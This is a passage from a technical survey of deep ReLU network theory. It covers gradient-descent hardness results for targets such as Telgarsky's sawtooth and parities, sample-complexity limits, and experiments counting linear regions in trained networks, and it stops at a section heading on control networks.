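Malach and Shalev-Shwartz conjectured that gradient-based training of a deep network fails whenever shallow networks can do no better than guess. *The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks* (Malach, Yehudai and colleagues, 2021) proves a version of this for gradient descent. It considers a sequence of targets f₁, f₂, …, where fₙ becomes harder as n grows. A class of networks weakly approximates the sequence if it beats a constant guess by at least 1/p(n) for some polynomial p. Even an advantage of one in a million for every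 n is enough.

In the theorem, the inputs are uniformly distributed on [0, 1]^d, and shallow means two hidden layers of ReLUs with width up to 2d·α^d. Suppose no such network beats the constant guess by more than 1/α. Then T + 1 steps of gradient descent, on a network of any depth with p parameters, lower the loss by at most

21·K²·C²·max(1, η²)·√(dp)·T²/α.

Here η is the learning rate, C bounds the size of the target, and K measures how smoothly the network's output depends on its weights and inputs near the starting point. If α grows faster than any polynomial in n while the other quantities grow only polynomially, the possible improvement tends to zero.

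The proof generalises the cancellation argument. Near the starting weights, the derivative of the output with respect to each weight is a smooth function of the input, and a wide shallow network can approximate any such function. If the target correlated noticeably with one of these derivatives, the shallow network that approximates that derivative would also weakly approximate the target. By assumption no shallow network does, so every component of the gradient contains almost no information about the target.

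Telgarsky's function meets the condition. Its labels alternate between 1 and −1 on 2ⁿ equal intervals, and a network with at most √n layers of width w can improve on a constant guess by at most (4w)^√n/2ⁿ. For n = 100 and w = 32, this bound is about one billionth. So gradient descent cannot learn the function, even with a deep network that could represent it exactly.

The theorem depends on several conditions:

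- **Initialisation.** The smoothness condition must hold within a distance of at least 1/n from the starting weights. The common Xavier initialisation satisfies it with high probability for networks with smooth activation functions. ReLU networks don't satisfy it, because their derivatives jump when a neuron switches. Malach and colleagues believe they could extend the proof to ReLU when the inputs are uniform. (The total-variation argument for the sawtooth already allows such jumps, but it covers one step at a time.)
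- **Noise.** The updates use the exact gradient of the expected loss. With further assumptions on the initialisation, the result still holds when random noise is added to the weights at each step. It does not extend to stochastic gradient descent.
- **Precision.** Rescaling a tiny gradient to a fixed length would get around the bound in exact arithmetic. On a real computer the gradient is so small that it is practically zero, so there is nothing useful to rescale.

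Malach and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the target's slope, which grows exponentially with n. Their theorem doesn't cover the radial functions that Eldan and Shamir used to separate networks with one hidden layer from those with two, because shallow networks seem able to weakly approximate them. They leave open whether deeper networks can learn these functions to arbitrary accuracy.

### What single examples make possible

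The restriction to exact gradients is essential. Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, prove that for every class of true-or-false functions that some algorithm can learn in polynomial time, there is a network of polynomial size, with suitable starting weights, that reaches almost the same accuracy when trained by stochastic gradient descent on one example at a time. The starting weights don't depend on which function in the class is the target, but they are far from random. They make the network work like a computer that uses the weights as its memory, and each training example triggers the next step of the computation.

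Parity functions show why individual examples matter. The inputs are n numbers, each 1 or −1, and the label is the product of an unknown subset of them. Each example gives one linear equation about the subset, so an algorithm can find the subset by solving these equations together. Averaging over all examples destroys this information, because any two different parity functions are uncorrelated.

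Abbe and Sandon prove that, for large n, a network of polynomial size trained on parities by full gradient descent for fewer than 2^(n/10) steps cannot reach an accuracy of 1/2 + 2^(−n/10), whatever its starting weights. The result assumes a learning rate of at most 2^(n/10), a limit on the size of the derivatives, and noise of variance at least 2^(−n/10) added at each step.

A function that needs very few linear regions can still be hard for gradient descent to learn, and parities are an example. A parity is the product of k inputs that each equal 1 or −1. The product depends only on the sum of the inputs, which takes k + 1 values, so a network with one hidden layer can compute it as a zigzag function of the sum with k linear pieces.

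The positive theorem matters because it means that any proof of failure for stochastic gradient descent has to restrict the network or its initialisation. It doesn't give a practical way to learn the sawtooth. Anyone who knows the target could put it directly into the starting weights, and Abbe and Sandon see no obvious reason to replace a general learning algorithm with an imitation of it. They conjecture that, with random starting weights, even noiseless stochastic gradient descent fails when the average squared correlation between the target and the random network's output is smaller than any inverse polynomial. The sawtooth probably meets this condition, because its correlation with an output of total variation V is at most V · 2^(−(L+3)), and with the standard initialisation V doesn't grow with depth on average.

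### Enough data, but no way to find the weights

A lack of data does not explain why gradient descent fails on the sawtooth. *A Function-Space Dichotomy for Compositional Learning* (Ganguli and Constantinescu, 2026) compares how many samples two methods need. The first is regression with the neural tangent kernel, which describes training in the limit of very wide layers, where the weights barely move. This regression predicts the output at a new input by combining the training outputs according to a fixed measure of similarity between inputs. The second is the best possible estimator for networks of a given depth, width and weight norm.

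For inputs on a circle, the kernel assigns a wave of frequency k a weight proportional to D²/k², where D is the kernel's depth. High frequencies therefore get little weight, and extra depth raises the weight of every frequency by the same factor. The L-fold sawtooth is concentrated at frequency 2^(L−1), so its squared norm in the kernel's function space grows like 4^L. Ganguli and Constantinescu conclude that kernel regression needs at least on the order of 4^L/(D²ε²) samples for a root-mean-square error of ε. The best estimator needs at most about L⁴/ε², up to logarithmic factors. For L = 12, 4^L is about 17 million and L⁴ is about 21,000.

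The exponent in the kernel bound is less certain than the exponential growth. The proof takes a bound for the hardest function of a given norm and applies it to the sawtooth. A kernel method tuned to the right frequency range has to estimate about 2^L Fourier coefficients, which suggests that on the order of 2^L noisy samples could be enough. The gap is exponential either way, but it would appear at larger L.

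The best estimator needs so few samples because the sawtooth network is small. With ten layers of two neurons, it has 61 weights and biases, so a moderate amount of data rules out nearly all wrong settings. The estimator is defined as the network in the class that best fits the samples, but the theorem doesn't show how to find it. Trying just ten values for each parameter would mean checking 10^61 combinations. Gradient descent avoids this search by following the slope of the loss, but for this target the slope leads to the constant function 1/2.

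Ganguli and Constantinescu also found that no run recovered the sawtooth for L of about 5 or more, and the test loss stayed near 1/12. They varied depth and width, added skip connections and layer normalisation, replaced ReLU with smooth activations and tried two optimisers. A five-fold sawtooth has only 32 pieces, whereas a [32, 32, 32] network with one input has about 97 at random weights. The network could therefore produce more than enough pieces for five folds, and the difficulty was putting the breakpoints in the right places with the right slopes.

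Their contrasting example is the product of four unknown inputs out of 30. With 10,000 samples, a trained network with one hidden layer reached a test error of about 3 × 10^(−7), while the kernel did no better than predicting a constant. So training can find features that a fixed kernel misses. But a zigzag with four pieces computes this target, and the network learned it without extra depth.

### How large the weights must be

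Two measures of weight size lead to opposite conclusions about how large the sawtooth's weights must be. Ganguli and Constantinescu add up the weight sizes of the layers. Each tent map contributes 6, so the total for the L-fold sawtooth is at most 6L, or 60 for L = 10.

*Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (Nakhleh and Nowak, 2026) measures a network by multiplying the weights along each path from input to output and adding up the absolute values of these products. A function's norm is essentially the smallest such total among networks of any width that compute it. For functions of one variable, the paper proves that allowing more layers can reduce this norm by at most a factor of two.

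The L-fold sawtooth has 2^L − 1 breakpoints inside the interval, and its slope changes by 2^(L+1) at each. With one hidden layer, its norm is at least the sum of these changes. At any depth, it is therefore at least

(2^L − 1) · 2^L,

which is 1,047,552 for L = 10.

The results differ because multiplying every layer by a number a multiplies the output of an L-layer network by a^L, but multiplies a penalty summed over the layers only by a. The sawtooth relies on this compounding. If the tents are lower than 1/2, composing them repeatedly produces only a single tent, which shrinks with each added layer.

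The additive measure is probably more relevant to ordinary training, because weight decay, the usual penalty on large weights, adds up the squares of all the weights. The squares of the four weights between two layers of the sawtooth network sum to 40. The expected sum between two layers of width 32 at the standard initialisation is 64. Weight decay therefore doesn't penalise the sawtooth unusually heavily, and the main obstacle is coordinating the layers.

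A bound on the path norm also doesn't limit the number of pieces. Dividing the output of the ten-fold sawtooth by about 2.1 million reduces its norm to 1, but the function still has 1,024 pieces. The norm limits how large the oscillations can be, so a network with a small norm could have many regions and still be nearly smooth.

### Functions that samples cannot pin down

For other targets, data can be the obstacle. *Proof of the Theory-to-Practice Gap in Deep Learning* (Grohs and Voigtlaender, 2021) considers all functions of d variables that ReLU networks with n weights can approximate to within n^(−α), for every n. It studies how well any method, including gradient descent, can recover such a function from its values at m points.

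To keep the error below ε at every input, the number of samples m must grow at least like ε^(−d), where d is the input dimension, however large α is. For d = 10 and ε = 0.01, that is of order 10^20 samples. If the class allows unlimited depth, the error doesn't fall as any power of m. The limits are milder for the average squared error. Its square root can fall almost as fast as m^(−1/2) when α is large, and never faster than m^(−3/2). Grohs and Voigtlaender stress that a good rate doesn't imply that an efficient algorithm exists.

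The limit is strict because a small network can produce a very narrow bump. If the bump lies between the sample points, no method can tell the function from zero. Depth makes this worse because bounded weights in successive layers multiply, which allows steeper and narrower bumps.

*Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable* (Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender, 2022) gives explicit lower bounds on the number of samples needed. A network with two inputs, three hidden layers of width at most 6 and weights between −2 and 2 has at most 109 parameters, but learning such networks with a guaranteed error below 1/1,024 everywhere takes at least 1,327,104 samples. The bound holds even if each sample point is chosen based on the earlier ones.

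The same paper has a milder example from actual training. A network trained on 1,000 samples of a function that contains sin(50x), or about eight waves per unit of input, had an average error of 0.0028 but a maximum error of 0.19.

These limits have little to do with exponential region counts. With two inputs, a single narrow bump needs only a few regions, but it is hard to find because it is steep and its position is unknown.

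### Where training provably gains from depth

In *Optimization-Based Separations for Neural Networks*, Safran and Lee (2021) gave what they believe is the first proof that gradient descent can exploit this kind of approximation advantage. The target is a ball indicator, which is 1 for inputs within a certain distance of the origin and 0 elsewhere. The data distribution is the same in every direction.

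The stronger network has a hidden layer of smooth, S-shaped units with fixed random weights. Gradient descent trains only the output neuron, which clips its result to between 0 and 1. The numbers of units, samples and steps needed for a given accuracy grow only polynomially with the number of inputs d.

Without the clipping, one hidden layer is not enough. For some distributions, any algorithm that returns such a network must run for exponentially long to get the network's mean squared error below c/d⁴, for some constant c. This bound is small when d is large. Safran and Lee prove that for other distributions, standard gradient descent on the shallow network can't get the error below a constant in reasonable time.

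This advantage comes from the second nonlinearity, which clips the sum of the hidden units and so can reproduce the ball's sharp edge, something a plain sum of smooth units can't do in high dimensions. It doesn't come from exponentially many regions. The hidden units are smooth, so the network has no linear regions in the usual sense. Even if they were ReLUs, the output neuron would receive an affine function on each region of the hidden layer, and clipping could cut that region into at most three, so the second nonlinearity could at most triple the count.

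Other proofs concern hierarchical functions, in which simple features combine into more complex ones. Safran and Lee describe a result by Allen-Zhu and Li in which deep networks with quadratic activations learn certain classes of functions level by level. They also describe a result by Chen and colleagues in which a network with two hidden layers and d inputs learns polynomials of degree p with width of order d^(p/2), whereas networks in the kernel regime need d^p. For d = 100 and p = 4, these widths are of order 10,000 and 100 million. The comparison is only with kernel training, so it leaves open whether a shallow network trained in the ordinary way could do as well.

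These polynomial targets don't require exponentially many regions at ordinary accuracy either. A ReLU network needs many linear pieces to approximate x² only at very high accuracy. A network with quadratic activations computes polynomials directly and has no linear regions.

Ganguli and Constantinescu cite 2023 and 2024 work by Cagnetta and colleagues in which deep convolutional networks learn hierarchical classification tasks from fewer samples than kernel methods need. This advantage doesn't depend on a sawtooth-like target. In July 2026, Ganguli and Constantinescu still listed the question of which compositional targets stochastic gradient descent can learn as open.

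## Regions counted in small networks after training

The proofs about gradient descent cover chosen targets and simplified forms of training, so they don't establish how many regions an ordinary training run produces. In a small network, researchers can pause training and count the regions. The [32, 32, 32] network with two inputs is a good test because its possible region counts differ so widely. Training would have to multiply the predicted 4,608 regions by about 7,500 to reach the 34,668,544 that some weights give.

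### Training on handwritten digits

Hanin and Rolnick trained fully connected networks of several sizes on MNIST for 20 epochs (passes through the training images). They used Adam, a variant of stochastic gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight. Every network reached a test accuracy between 95 and 98 per cent. During training, they counted the regions along 100 lines in each of six runs, where each line passed through the origin and a training image.

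Along a line through input space, all the networks started with about one region per neuron. The number fell slightly early in training, then rose, and stayed within a small factor of its starting value throughout. In a network with three hidden layers of 32 neurons, some choices of weights would give 35,937 regions along such a line, about 370 times the number of neurons.

The number of regions in a plane followed the same course. It began near N²/2, where N is the number of neurons, dipped slightly and then recovered. Hanin and Rolnick averaged these counts over ten runs, with five planes per run. They graph the counts and describe the changes in words, without giving numbers.

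In 12 runs, Hanin and Rolnick measured the distance from 10,000 random points to the nearest boundary between regions. Across all networks and epochs, the average distance stayed roughly between 0.4/N and 1.5/N. It first grew and then shrank, which fits the dip and rebound in the region counts. They speculate that networks first learn general patterns, with larger regions, and later fit individual images, with smaller ones.

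MNIST is a simple task, so a network has little need to add regions. Hanin and Rolnick therefore replaced some of the labels with random ones, which a [32, 32, 32] network can only learn by memorising individual images. Averaged over 40 runs and 100 lines, the number of regions increased slightly with more random labels but never changed by more than a small constant factor.

The choice of lines weakens this result. A line through the origin and one image contains that image at every level of brightness but normally no other training image, so memorising a wrong label for another image need not add any pieces to the line. The counts are therefore good evidence that memorisation doesn't break up the input space everywhere, but little evidence about the space between images.

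### Exact counts over the whole range of inputs

Serra and colleagues avoided having to choose a slice by using very small networks. They divided 22 neurons between two hidden layers in different ways and, for each division, trained ten networks on MNIST for 20 epochs. They then used a mixed-integer solver to count every region within the cube where all 784 pixel values lie between 0 and 1.

Their upper bound for networks of this kind depends strongly on the order of the layers. It is 9,109 with four neurons in the first layer and 18 in the second, but 4,192,510 when the sizes are swapped. The counts in the trained networks were asymmetric in a similar way, so a narrow first layer seems to limit the number of regions in practice too.

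The experiment can't show whether training makes use of depth, because a second layer doesn't raise the maximum number of regions when there are more inputs than neurons. Serra and colleagues also found that, among networks with at least four neurons in each layer, those with more regions tended to have lower training and test errors. But these networks also had different layer widths, which could have affected both the errors and the number of regions.

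Plate, Ganzer and colleagues (2026) also note in *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* that trained networks usually have fewer regions than the upper bounds allow. They study optimisation problems that contain a trained network, such as choosing the design of a chemical plant when a network predicts how each process behaves. The solver has to determine which neurons are on, so it may have to examine every region in the relevant range of inputs.

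One method removes regions after training. It first shifts the biases of neurons that are almost always off until they are always off, and deletes them. It then merges neurons whose activation patterns are highly correlated, and finally makes neurons that are almost always on permanently active. On a problem with three networks, this reduced the solver's running time by 40 to 50 per cent, and the solutions were within 1 per cent of the reference. At least in these networks, many of the regions left by training made little difference to the result.

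### Memorising random points in a plane

All the regions of a network with two inputs can be counted. Hanin and Rolnick scattered random points in the plane, gave each a random binary label, and trained networks with three hidden layers of 32 neurons to memorise the labels for 2,000 epochs, with 40 runs. The networks started with about 4,608 regions. The number rose during training, and rose more when there was more to memorise. The exception was the hardest version of the task, on which training essentially failed, perhaps because the network was too small.

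Neither the learning rate nor the scale of the initial weights strongly affected the number of regions. With 5,000 points, no learning rate produced more than a small multiple of the starting number. A rate of 0.001, used in all the other experiments, gave the most regions, and 0.01 was too large for the network to learn. At equal accuracy, networks with larger initial weights had more regions, but a badly chosen scale kept a network from reaching high accuracy.

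Training did not produce exponentially many regions here, and the task doesn't require them. Straight lines between n points in the plane can divide the area they span into at most 2n − 5 triangles, and a continuous function that is affine on each triangle can take any chosen value at every point. Memorising 5,000 labels therefore requires at most about 10,000 regions, roughly twice the number the network has at the start.

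Adding more points doesn't solve this problem. Random labels could require 34 million regions only if there were at least 17 million points. But Telgarsky's bound for random labels implies that, with high probability, a [32, 32, 32] network mislabels at least a quarter of about five million such points, whatever its weights. Training on random labels therefore can't reward this network for reaching its maximum number of regions.

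### When memorisation fails

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Expressivity Saturation*, repeated the test with the same architecture but trained for much longer, and they published the counts in full. They trained with Adam on random points with random labels, in batches of 32. Their program counts regions by starting in one, crossing each of its boundaries into the neighbouring regions, and repeating this from each new region until it finds no more. They counted only regions that reach into the square where both inputs lie between −1 and 1. The table gives averages over five runs.

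| Points | Start | Epoch 100 | Epoch 1,000 | Epoch 10,000 | Epoch 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1,151 | 1,219 | 1,784 | 1,950 | 2,436 |
| 500 | 1,151 | 1,511 | 2,730 | 3,929 | 4,229 |
| 1,000 | 1,153 | 1,288 | 2,233 | 2,774 | 3,152 |
| 2,000 | 1,154 | 1,457 | 1,360 | 1,502 | 1,925 |
| 5,000 | 1,151 | 289 | 97 | 452 | 621 |
| 10,000 | 1,152 | 41 | 44 | 68 | 41 |

The highest average was 4,341 regions, at epoch 30,000 with 500 points. That is less than four times the starting number and about 1/8,000 of the maximum possible. It is also more than the task needs, since 500 points require at most 995 triangles.

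With 5,000 or 10,000 points, the number of regions fell sharply, which Qi and colleagues call expressivity saturation. They plot the training accuracy but don't list the values in a table. Their pictures of the trained networks show that with 10,000 points the network failed to form an effective boundary between the classes. The low counts therefore come from networks that didn't learn the task, so they aren't evidence that a network can memorise many points with few regions.

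Every neuron that switches somewhere inside the square adds at least one region, so a count of 41 also implies that on average at most 40 of the 96 neurons switched there. The others, more than half the network, were always on or always off inside the square and no longer added regions. Qi and colleagues don't establish what causes this, and they leave the connection to known problems in optimisation for future work.

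These counts cover only the square, so they are not directly comparable with the prediction of 4,608 for the whole plane. The square starts with about a quarter of that number. Training can therefore change the count in the square by moving existing boundaries into or out of it, without changing the total in the plane. The rise from 1,151 to 4,341 could in principle consist entirely of regions that started outside the square.

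This may partly explain a disagreement between the two sets of experiments. With 5,000 points, Hanin and Rolnick found that the number of regions rose slightly over the whole plane, while Qi and colleagues found that it fell by more than 90 per cent within the square by epoch 1,000. The training settings also differed. Hanin and Rolnick used batches of 128 examples, which give less noisy gradients than batches of 32, and initial biases very close to zero. Neither team tested which difference matters.

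Qi and colleagues varied two parts of their training setup, using 5,000 points and counting regions at epoch 10,000. The usual setup gave 452 regions. Xavier initialisation, which scales the initial weights differently, gave 579, and plain stochastic gradient descent in place of Adam gave 962. They describe all three as collapsed, but 962 is only 16 per cent below the usual starting value, so the size of the fall depends on the optimiser.

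A shortcut that adds the first hidden layer's output to the third's did not prevent the collapse. With 10,000 points, networks with the shortcut had 48, 115 and 98 regions at epoch 10,000 for widths of 16, 32 and 64.

The reported margins of error are probably too small. Random networks with several layers normally differ in their number of regions, but here the region counts before training had a standard deviation of at most 3 for each number of points. The five runs may have started from the same or nearly the same weights, in which case they show little about how the results vary between initialisations.

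### Three inputs and easier tasks

With three inputs, the decline was much milder. Qi and colleagues trained networks for 100 epochs on between 10,000 and 100,000 random points in a cube. A [32, 32, 32] network started with about 12,657 regions in the cube. It ended with 12,209 when trained on 10,000 points and 6,163 when trained on 100,000. The folding construction gives this architecture at least 5.5 billion regions.

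The results for a smaller network are partly at odds with the idea that difficult tasks reduce the number of regions. A [16, 16, 16] network went from 868 regions to 1,281 when trained on 10,000 points. It has fewer than 1,000 weights and biases, so memorising 10,000 random labels should be harder for it than for the larger network, whose count fell slightly. The smaller network's count did fall for the largest data sets, to 608 for 100,000 points. Difficulty may contribute to the decline, but the number of inputs, the width of the network and the length of training also matter.

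The number of regions grew moderately when the tasks were learnable. Qi and colleagues trained networks on two standard data sets of 1,000 points each, one with two interlocking crescents and the other with five classes in concentric rings.

| Network | Start, crescents | Epoch 100, crescents | Start, rings | Epoch 100, rings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [16, 16, 16] | 206 | 467 | 207 | 436 |
| [32, 32, 32] | 1,151 | 1,725 | 1,154 | 2,505 |
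| [64, 64, 64] | 4,112 | 7,082 | 4,113 | 8,579 |

The number of regions grew by a factor of 1.5 to 2.3 in all six cases. The growth was uneven, and accuracy didn't follow the same pattern. These tasks also need few regions. A line with a few dozen bends can closely approximate a smooth curve between two crescents, so thousands of regions are already more than enough.

Other training choices can also matter. Qi and colleagues cite work by Zhang and Wu in which different optimisation techniques produced substantially different regions at similar test accuracy. Plate and colleagues report that penalising the absolute size of the weights can leave more neurons permanently on or off. They also report that dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, can make the resulting optimisation problems harder to solve. Most of the counts above come from a single training recipe, so they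 don't establish the highest number that other training methods could reach.

### Targets with a known number of pieces

A network can benefit from many more regions when fitting a regular pattern than when fitting random labels. For example, a 256 × 256 checkerboard has 65,536 squares. Two folding layers of width 32 divide the unit square into exactly that grid, so a network that learned to fold could reproduce the pattern with few neurons. Neither Hanin and Rolnick nor Qi and colleagues counted regions in networks trained on a target like this.

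Qi and colleagues ran a smaller test of the same kind with one input. Their targets were piecewise affine functions on [0, 1] with 4 to 32 pieces. They trained networks with three hidden layers of equal width, from 2 to 64 neurons per layer, and ran each combination of target and width three times. They counted a run as successful if the error was at most 0.02 at every point on a fine grid.

Three layers of width w can produce at most (w + 1)³ pieces. Fitting a target with Q pieces exactly therefore takes at least 3(Q^(1/3) − 1) neurons in total. The table compares this minimum, rounded up, with the smallest network that succeeded. The last column gives Q − 1, the number of neurons one hidden layer needs to produce Q pieces.

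| Pieces in target | Minimum for three layers | Smallest successful network | Enough in one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 108 | 3 |
| 8 | 3 | 150 | 7 |
| 12 | 4 | 138 | 11 |
| 16 | 5 | 144 | 15 |
| 24 | 6 | none up to 192 | 23 |
| 32 | 7 | none up to 192 | 31 |

A network needs at least the minimum size to compute a given target, but that size may not be enough. The comparison with one hidden layer is more informative because suitable weights always exist in that case. For 16 pieces, training needed almost ten times as many neurons as a single hidden layer with weights set by hand. For 32 pieces, it failed with six times as many.

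The difficulty probably lay in placing the breakpoints, as with the five-fold sawtooth, which also has 32 pieces. A shortage of pieces is unlikely to be the reason, because a network with 192 neurons has about 193 pieces over the whole line at random weights, although some lie outside [0, 1].

The exact thresholds are uncertain. The 8-piece target needed a larger network than the 12-piece target, probably by chance, since there were only three runs per size. The success rule is also strict, because a single misplaced corner can push the maximum error above 0.02 even when the average error is small. Longer training or a different training procedure might have succeeded with fewer neurons. Qi and colleagues therefore treat the results as a measure of how far their training procedure falls short, not as the smallest network sizes that could work.

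### Measured errors and theoretical rates

The approximation theorems can also be tested without counting regions, by comparing the errors they guarantee with the errors that trained networks reach. Adcock and Dexter (2020) did this in *The gap between theory and practice in function approximation*, training fully connected ReLU networks on up to about 1,000 samples of a known function, with 20 different sets of samples for each size. As a baseline, they used compressed sensing, which here means fitting a polynomial with a method that favours few large coefficients.

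One target was a very smooth function of eight variables,

exp(−(cos x₁ + … + cos x₈)/64).

The networks never got beyond three correct digits, while compressed sensing reached nearly eight. In theory, a ReLU network can match the polynomial, because Yarotsky's construction approximates products to high accuracy.

Part of the shortfall comes from the stopping rule. Most runs used single-precision arithmetic and stopped once the mean squared error on the samples fell to 5 × 10^(−7), which corresponds to a typical error of 0.0007. But other runs used double precision and continued until the mean squared error was a billion times smaller, and they were also rarely accurate to more than four digits on new inputs.

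The limits on samples that Grohs and Voigtlaender later proved concern the hardest functions in a large class, so they can't explain the result for the smooth function of eight variables. The same is true of the limits in *Theory-to-Practice Gap for Neural Networks and Neural Operators* (2025), which extends the analysis to networks that map one function to another. Compressed sensing reached nearly eight digits of accuracy from samples of the same kind, so the samples contained enough information, but standard training failed to use it.

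Adcock and Dexter support this reading by proving that some network architecture and training procedure can match the accuracy of compressed sensing on very smooth functions, with a similar number of samples. The network does so by approximating polynomials, so it does no better than compressed sensing and loses the flexibility of ordinary training.

That flexibility was an advantage on less smooth functions. For another function of eight variables, compressed sensing had a relative error of about 0.02, roughly five times that of the best networks. The comparison therefore shows that the accuracy of trained networks doesn't follow the order expected from the approximation theorems, not that they are generally worse than polynomials.

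Trained networks can fall short of high accuracy even when the target function needs few linear regions. The clearest example is a function with a sudden jump, equal to 1 where the sum of the inputs is at least zero and 0 elsewhere. Two neurons can approximate it with a steep ramp, which has only three linear regions, but an error of about 0.001 requires weights of about a million. The trained networks reached at most two correct digits, and their weights never grew large enough for higher accuracy. Adcock and Dexter point out that training started from small weights and used steadily shrinking steps, so the weights may never get that large.

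Depth did help on a rapidly oscillating function of one variable, log(sin(100x) + 2) + sin(10x), which has about 32 waves between −1 and 1. Networks with 10 or 20 hidden layers did better than shallower ones. With about 700 samples, a network with 20 layers of 200 neurons was as accurate as the better of two versions of compressed sensing. But it had 4,000 neurons, about 125 per wave, so it could follow the curve without exponentially many pieces. Widening the layers to 800 neurons made the results worse, because the networks fitted the samples but had sharp spikes between them.

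All these networks started from the same random seed, and the study covered only one type of architecture and loss function. Adcock and Dexter expect some variations to do better. They found that deeper networks were generally easier to train, as long as they were wide enough. This fits Hanin and Rolnick's suggestion that depth may be useful more for its effect on optimisation than for the additional functions it makes possible.

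## Where trained networks place their regions and whether the number matters

Training can move a network's regions without changing how many there are. Suppose a network with one input has 96 breakpoints spread evenly between 0 and 10. If training moves them all into the interval from 4 to 5, the network still has 97 pieces, but the density of breakpoints in that interval is ten times as high, and the function is a straight line on either side of it. Counts over whole planes or along random lines can fail to show a change like this because they mostly cover inputs that look nothing like the data.

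### Measuring density near the data

In *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, Patel and Montúfar define local complexity, a measure of the density of regions near the data. They keep the network's weights fixed and add independent normal noise, with a small standard deviation σ, to every bias. They then take the expected size of the region boundaries inside a small ball around an input x. This size is the number of breakpoints for one-dimensional inputs and the length of the boundaries for two-dimensional inputs. Dividing it by the ball's volume and letting the ball shrink gives a density at x. The local complexity is the average of this density over the data distribution.

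Without the bias noise, the density would be infinite on a boundary and zero everywhere else. For max(0, x − 1) with σ = 0.1, the density is about 4 breakpoints per unit length at x = 1 and about 0.000015 at x = 1.5. In general, each neuron contributes the steepness of its signal times the density of its bias. Hanin and Rolnick's formula for random networks has the same form, but here only the bias noise is random, and x comes from the data.

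Local complexity also depends on the scale of the weights. Doubling the neuron's weight and bias and halving its output weight leaves the function max(0, x − 1) unchanged, but the same noise moves the breakpoint half as far, so the density at x = 1 rises from 4 to 8. If the data cluster there, local complexity doubles although no region has moved. A change in local complexity during training can therefore come partly from the size of the weights.

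### Image classifiers during training

In *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018) made an early comparison of inputs near the data and far from it. They trained a fully connected network on MNIST until it classified every training image correctly. They moved the input around closed loops and counted how often a neuron switched on or off. One loop was a random ellipse, and others passed through three training images. Switches were rarer near the training images than elsewhere on the loops, and a picture of the last hidden layer's boundaries showed training points in areas with few boundaries.

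Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024), in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, followed the density through much longer training to study grokking, in which a network starts to do well on new inputs long after it has fitted its training data. Their measure is simpler than Patel and Montúfar's. Around each data point, they placed 50 corner points, 0.005 away in both directions along 25 random perpendicular axes. They then counted the neurons whose pre-activation had different signs at different corners, since the boundary of each such neuron crosses the neighbourhood. On a network trained on MNIST, this count changed in the same way over 20 checkpoints as an exact count of regions.

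The density near the data usually fell at first, rose until the network fitted the training set, and then fell again. In a network with four layers of 200 neurons trained on 1,000 MNIST images, the second decline began after about 10,000 steps, or 2,000 passes through the images. At about the same time, the network began to resist adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to cause a wrong answer. Training on random labels lengthened the rise and delayed the second decline.

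The regions moved away from the data and gathered around the decision boundary. Humayun and colleagues counted regions exactly in four planar patches of equal area, late in the training of another network with four layers of 200 neurons. Two patches near the decision boundary had 123,156 and 88,362 regions, and two patches away from it had 33,273 and 32,018, so the density was about three times as high near the boundary. A classifier needs its output to change sharply there, so it makes sense for breakpoints to collect nearby, but Humayun and colleagues could not explain why the breakpoints move so late.

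Even the densest patch is not evidence of exponential growth. Hanin and Rolnick estimate that a plane through the input space of a random network with 800 neurons crosses about 320,000 regions. The folding construction produces at least 2 × 10^16 regions with the same number of neurons, arranged in four layers of 200.

Batch normalisation is an important exception to this pattern. This common technique rescales each neuron's pre-activations using their average and spread over a batch of examples, which pulls region boundaries towards the data. In convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, it raised the density near the data and prevented the late gain in robustness. In a larger network trained on ImageNet with batch normalisation, the density kept rising throughout the run. The "always" in the paper's title is therefore true only for some training setups.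 Humayun and colleagues also observed the migration only with the Adam optimiser.

### What a low density implies

Patel and Montúfar prove two results that could explain why density and robustness change together. Both apply to networks with one output and data from a bounded set with a probability density. Neighbouring activation regions must also have different gradients, which is true for almost all weights.

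The first result concerns the dimension of what a layer represents. The local rank of a layer is the number of independent directions in which a small change to the input changes the layer's pre-activations, averaged over the data. With C_bias = 1/(σ√(2π)), the highest density of the bias noise, the published bound is

local complexity ≤ n₀ · C_bias · C_grad · (√LR₁ + … + √LR_L),

where n₀ is the number of inputs, LR_l is the local rank of layer l and C_grad limits the gradients.

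This bound is not correct as written. Take one input and one layer of four neurons, each with slope 1 and a breakpoint near the data. Each neuron contributes almost C_bias, so the local complexity is close to 4·C_bias. The local rank is 1, and even the larger of the paper's two definitions of C_grad gives 2, so the bound would be 2·C_bias. The error is in a step that compares the sum of the neurons' gradient lengths with the size of the whole layer's gradient matrix. That step needs the square root of the layer's width, not the number of inputs. The corrected bound is

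local complexity ≤ C_bias · C · (√(n₁·LR₁) + … + √(n_L·LR_L)),

where n_l is the width of layer l and C is the most that any layer's pre-activations can stretch a small change in the input. The conclusion survives: for given widths and a given C, a network whose layers respond to fewer directions has a lower limit on its local complexity.

In one experiment, Patel and Montúfar trained networks with four layers of 200 neurons to map 100 normally distributed inputs to two related outputs. Over six runs, the correlation between local complexity and local rank was 0.85 in the second layer, 0.96 in the third and 0.99 in the fourth. On MNIST, local rank changed in a more complicated way, but it also dropped at about the same time as the final fall in density.

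The second result concerns steepness. Patel and Montúfar define total variation over the data as the average length of the output's gradient. For one input spread evenly over [0, 1], this is the ordinary total variation. They prove that

local complexity ≥ c · L · TV / C_later − error terms,

where L is the number of layers, TV is the total variation over the data and C_later is the most that the layers after any given layer can amplify a change. A network with a low density near the data can therefore be steep there only if its later layers amplify changes strongly. Methods for finding adversarial examples usually follow the gradient, so a flat function gives them little to work with.

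The inequality is of little numerical use. The constant c equals C_bias · e^(−η²/(2σ²)), where η is a cutoff. The error terms are small only if most pre-activations are below η. For η = 1 and σ = 0.05, the noise level in one of the paper's illustrations, the exponential factor is about 10^(−87).

The experiments also support only part of the explanation. When the initial weights were twice the usual size, density and total variation both fell late in training on MNIST while robustness rose. With the usual initial weights, density still fell and robustness still rose, but total variation sometimes increased. Patel and Montúfar attribute this to stronger amplification in the later layers, which the theorem allows. A fall in total variation therefore can't fully explain why these networks became robust.

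### Networks that control a simulated body

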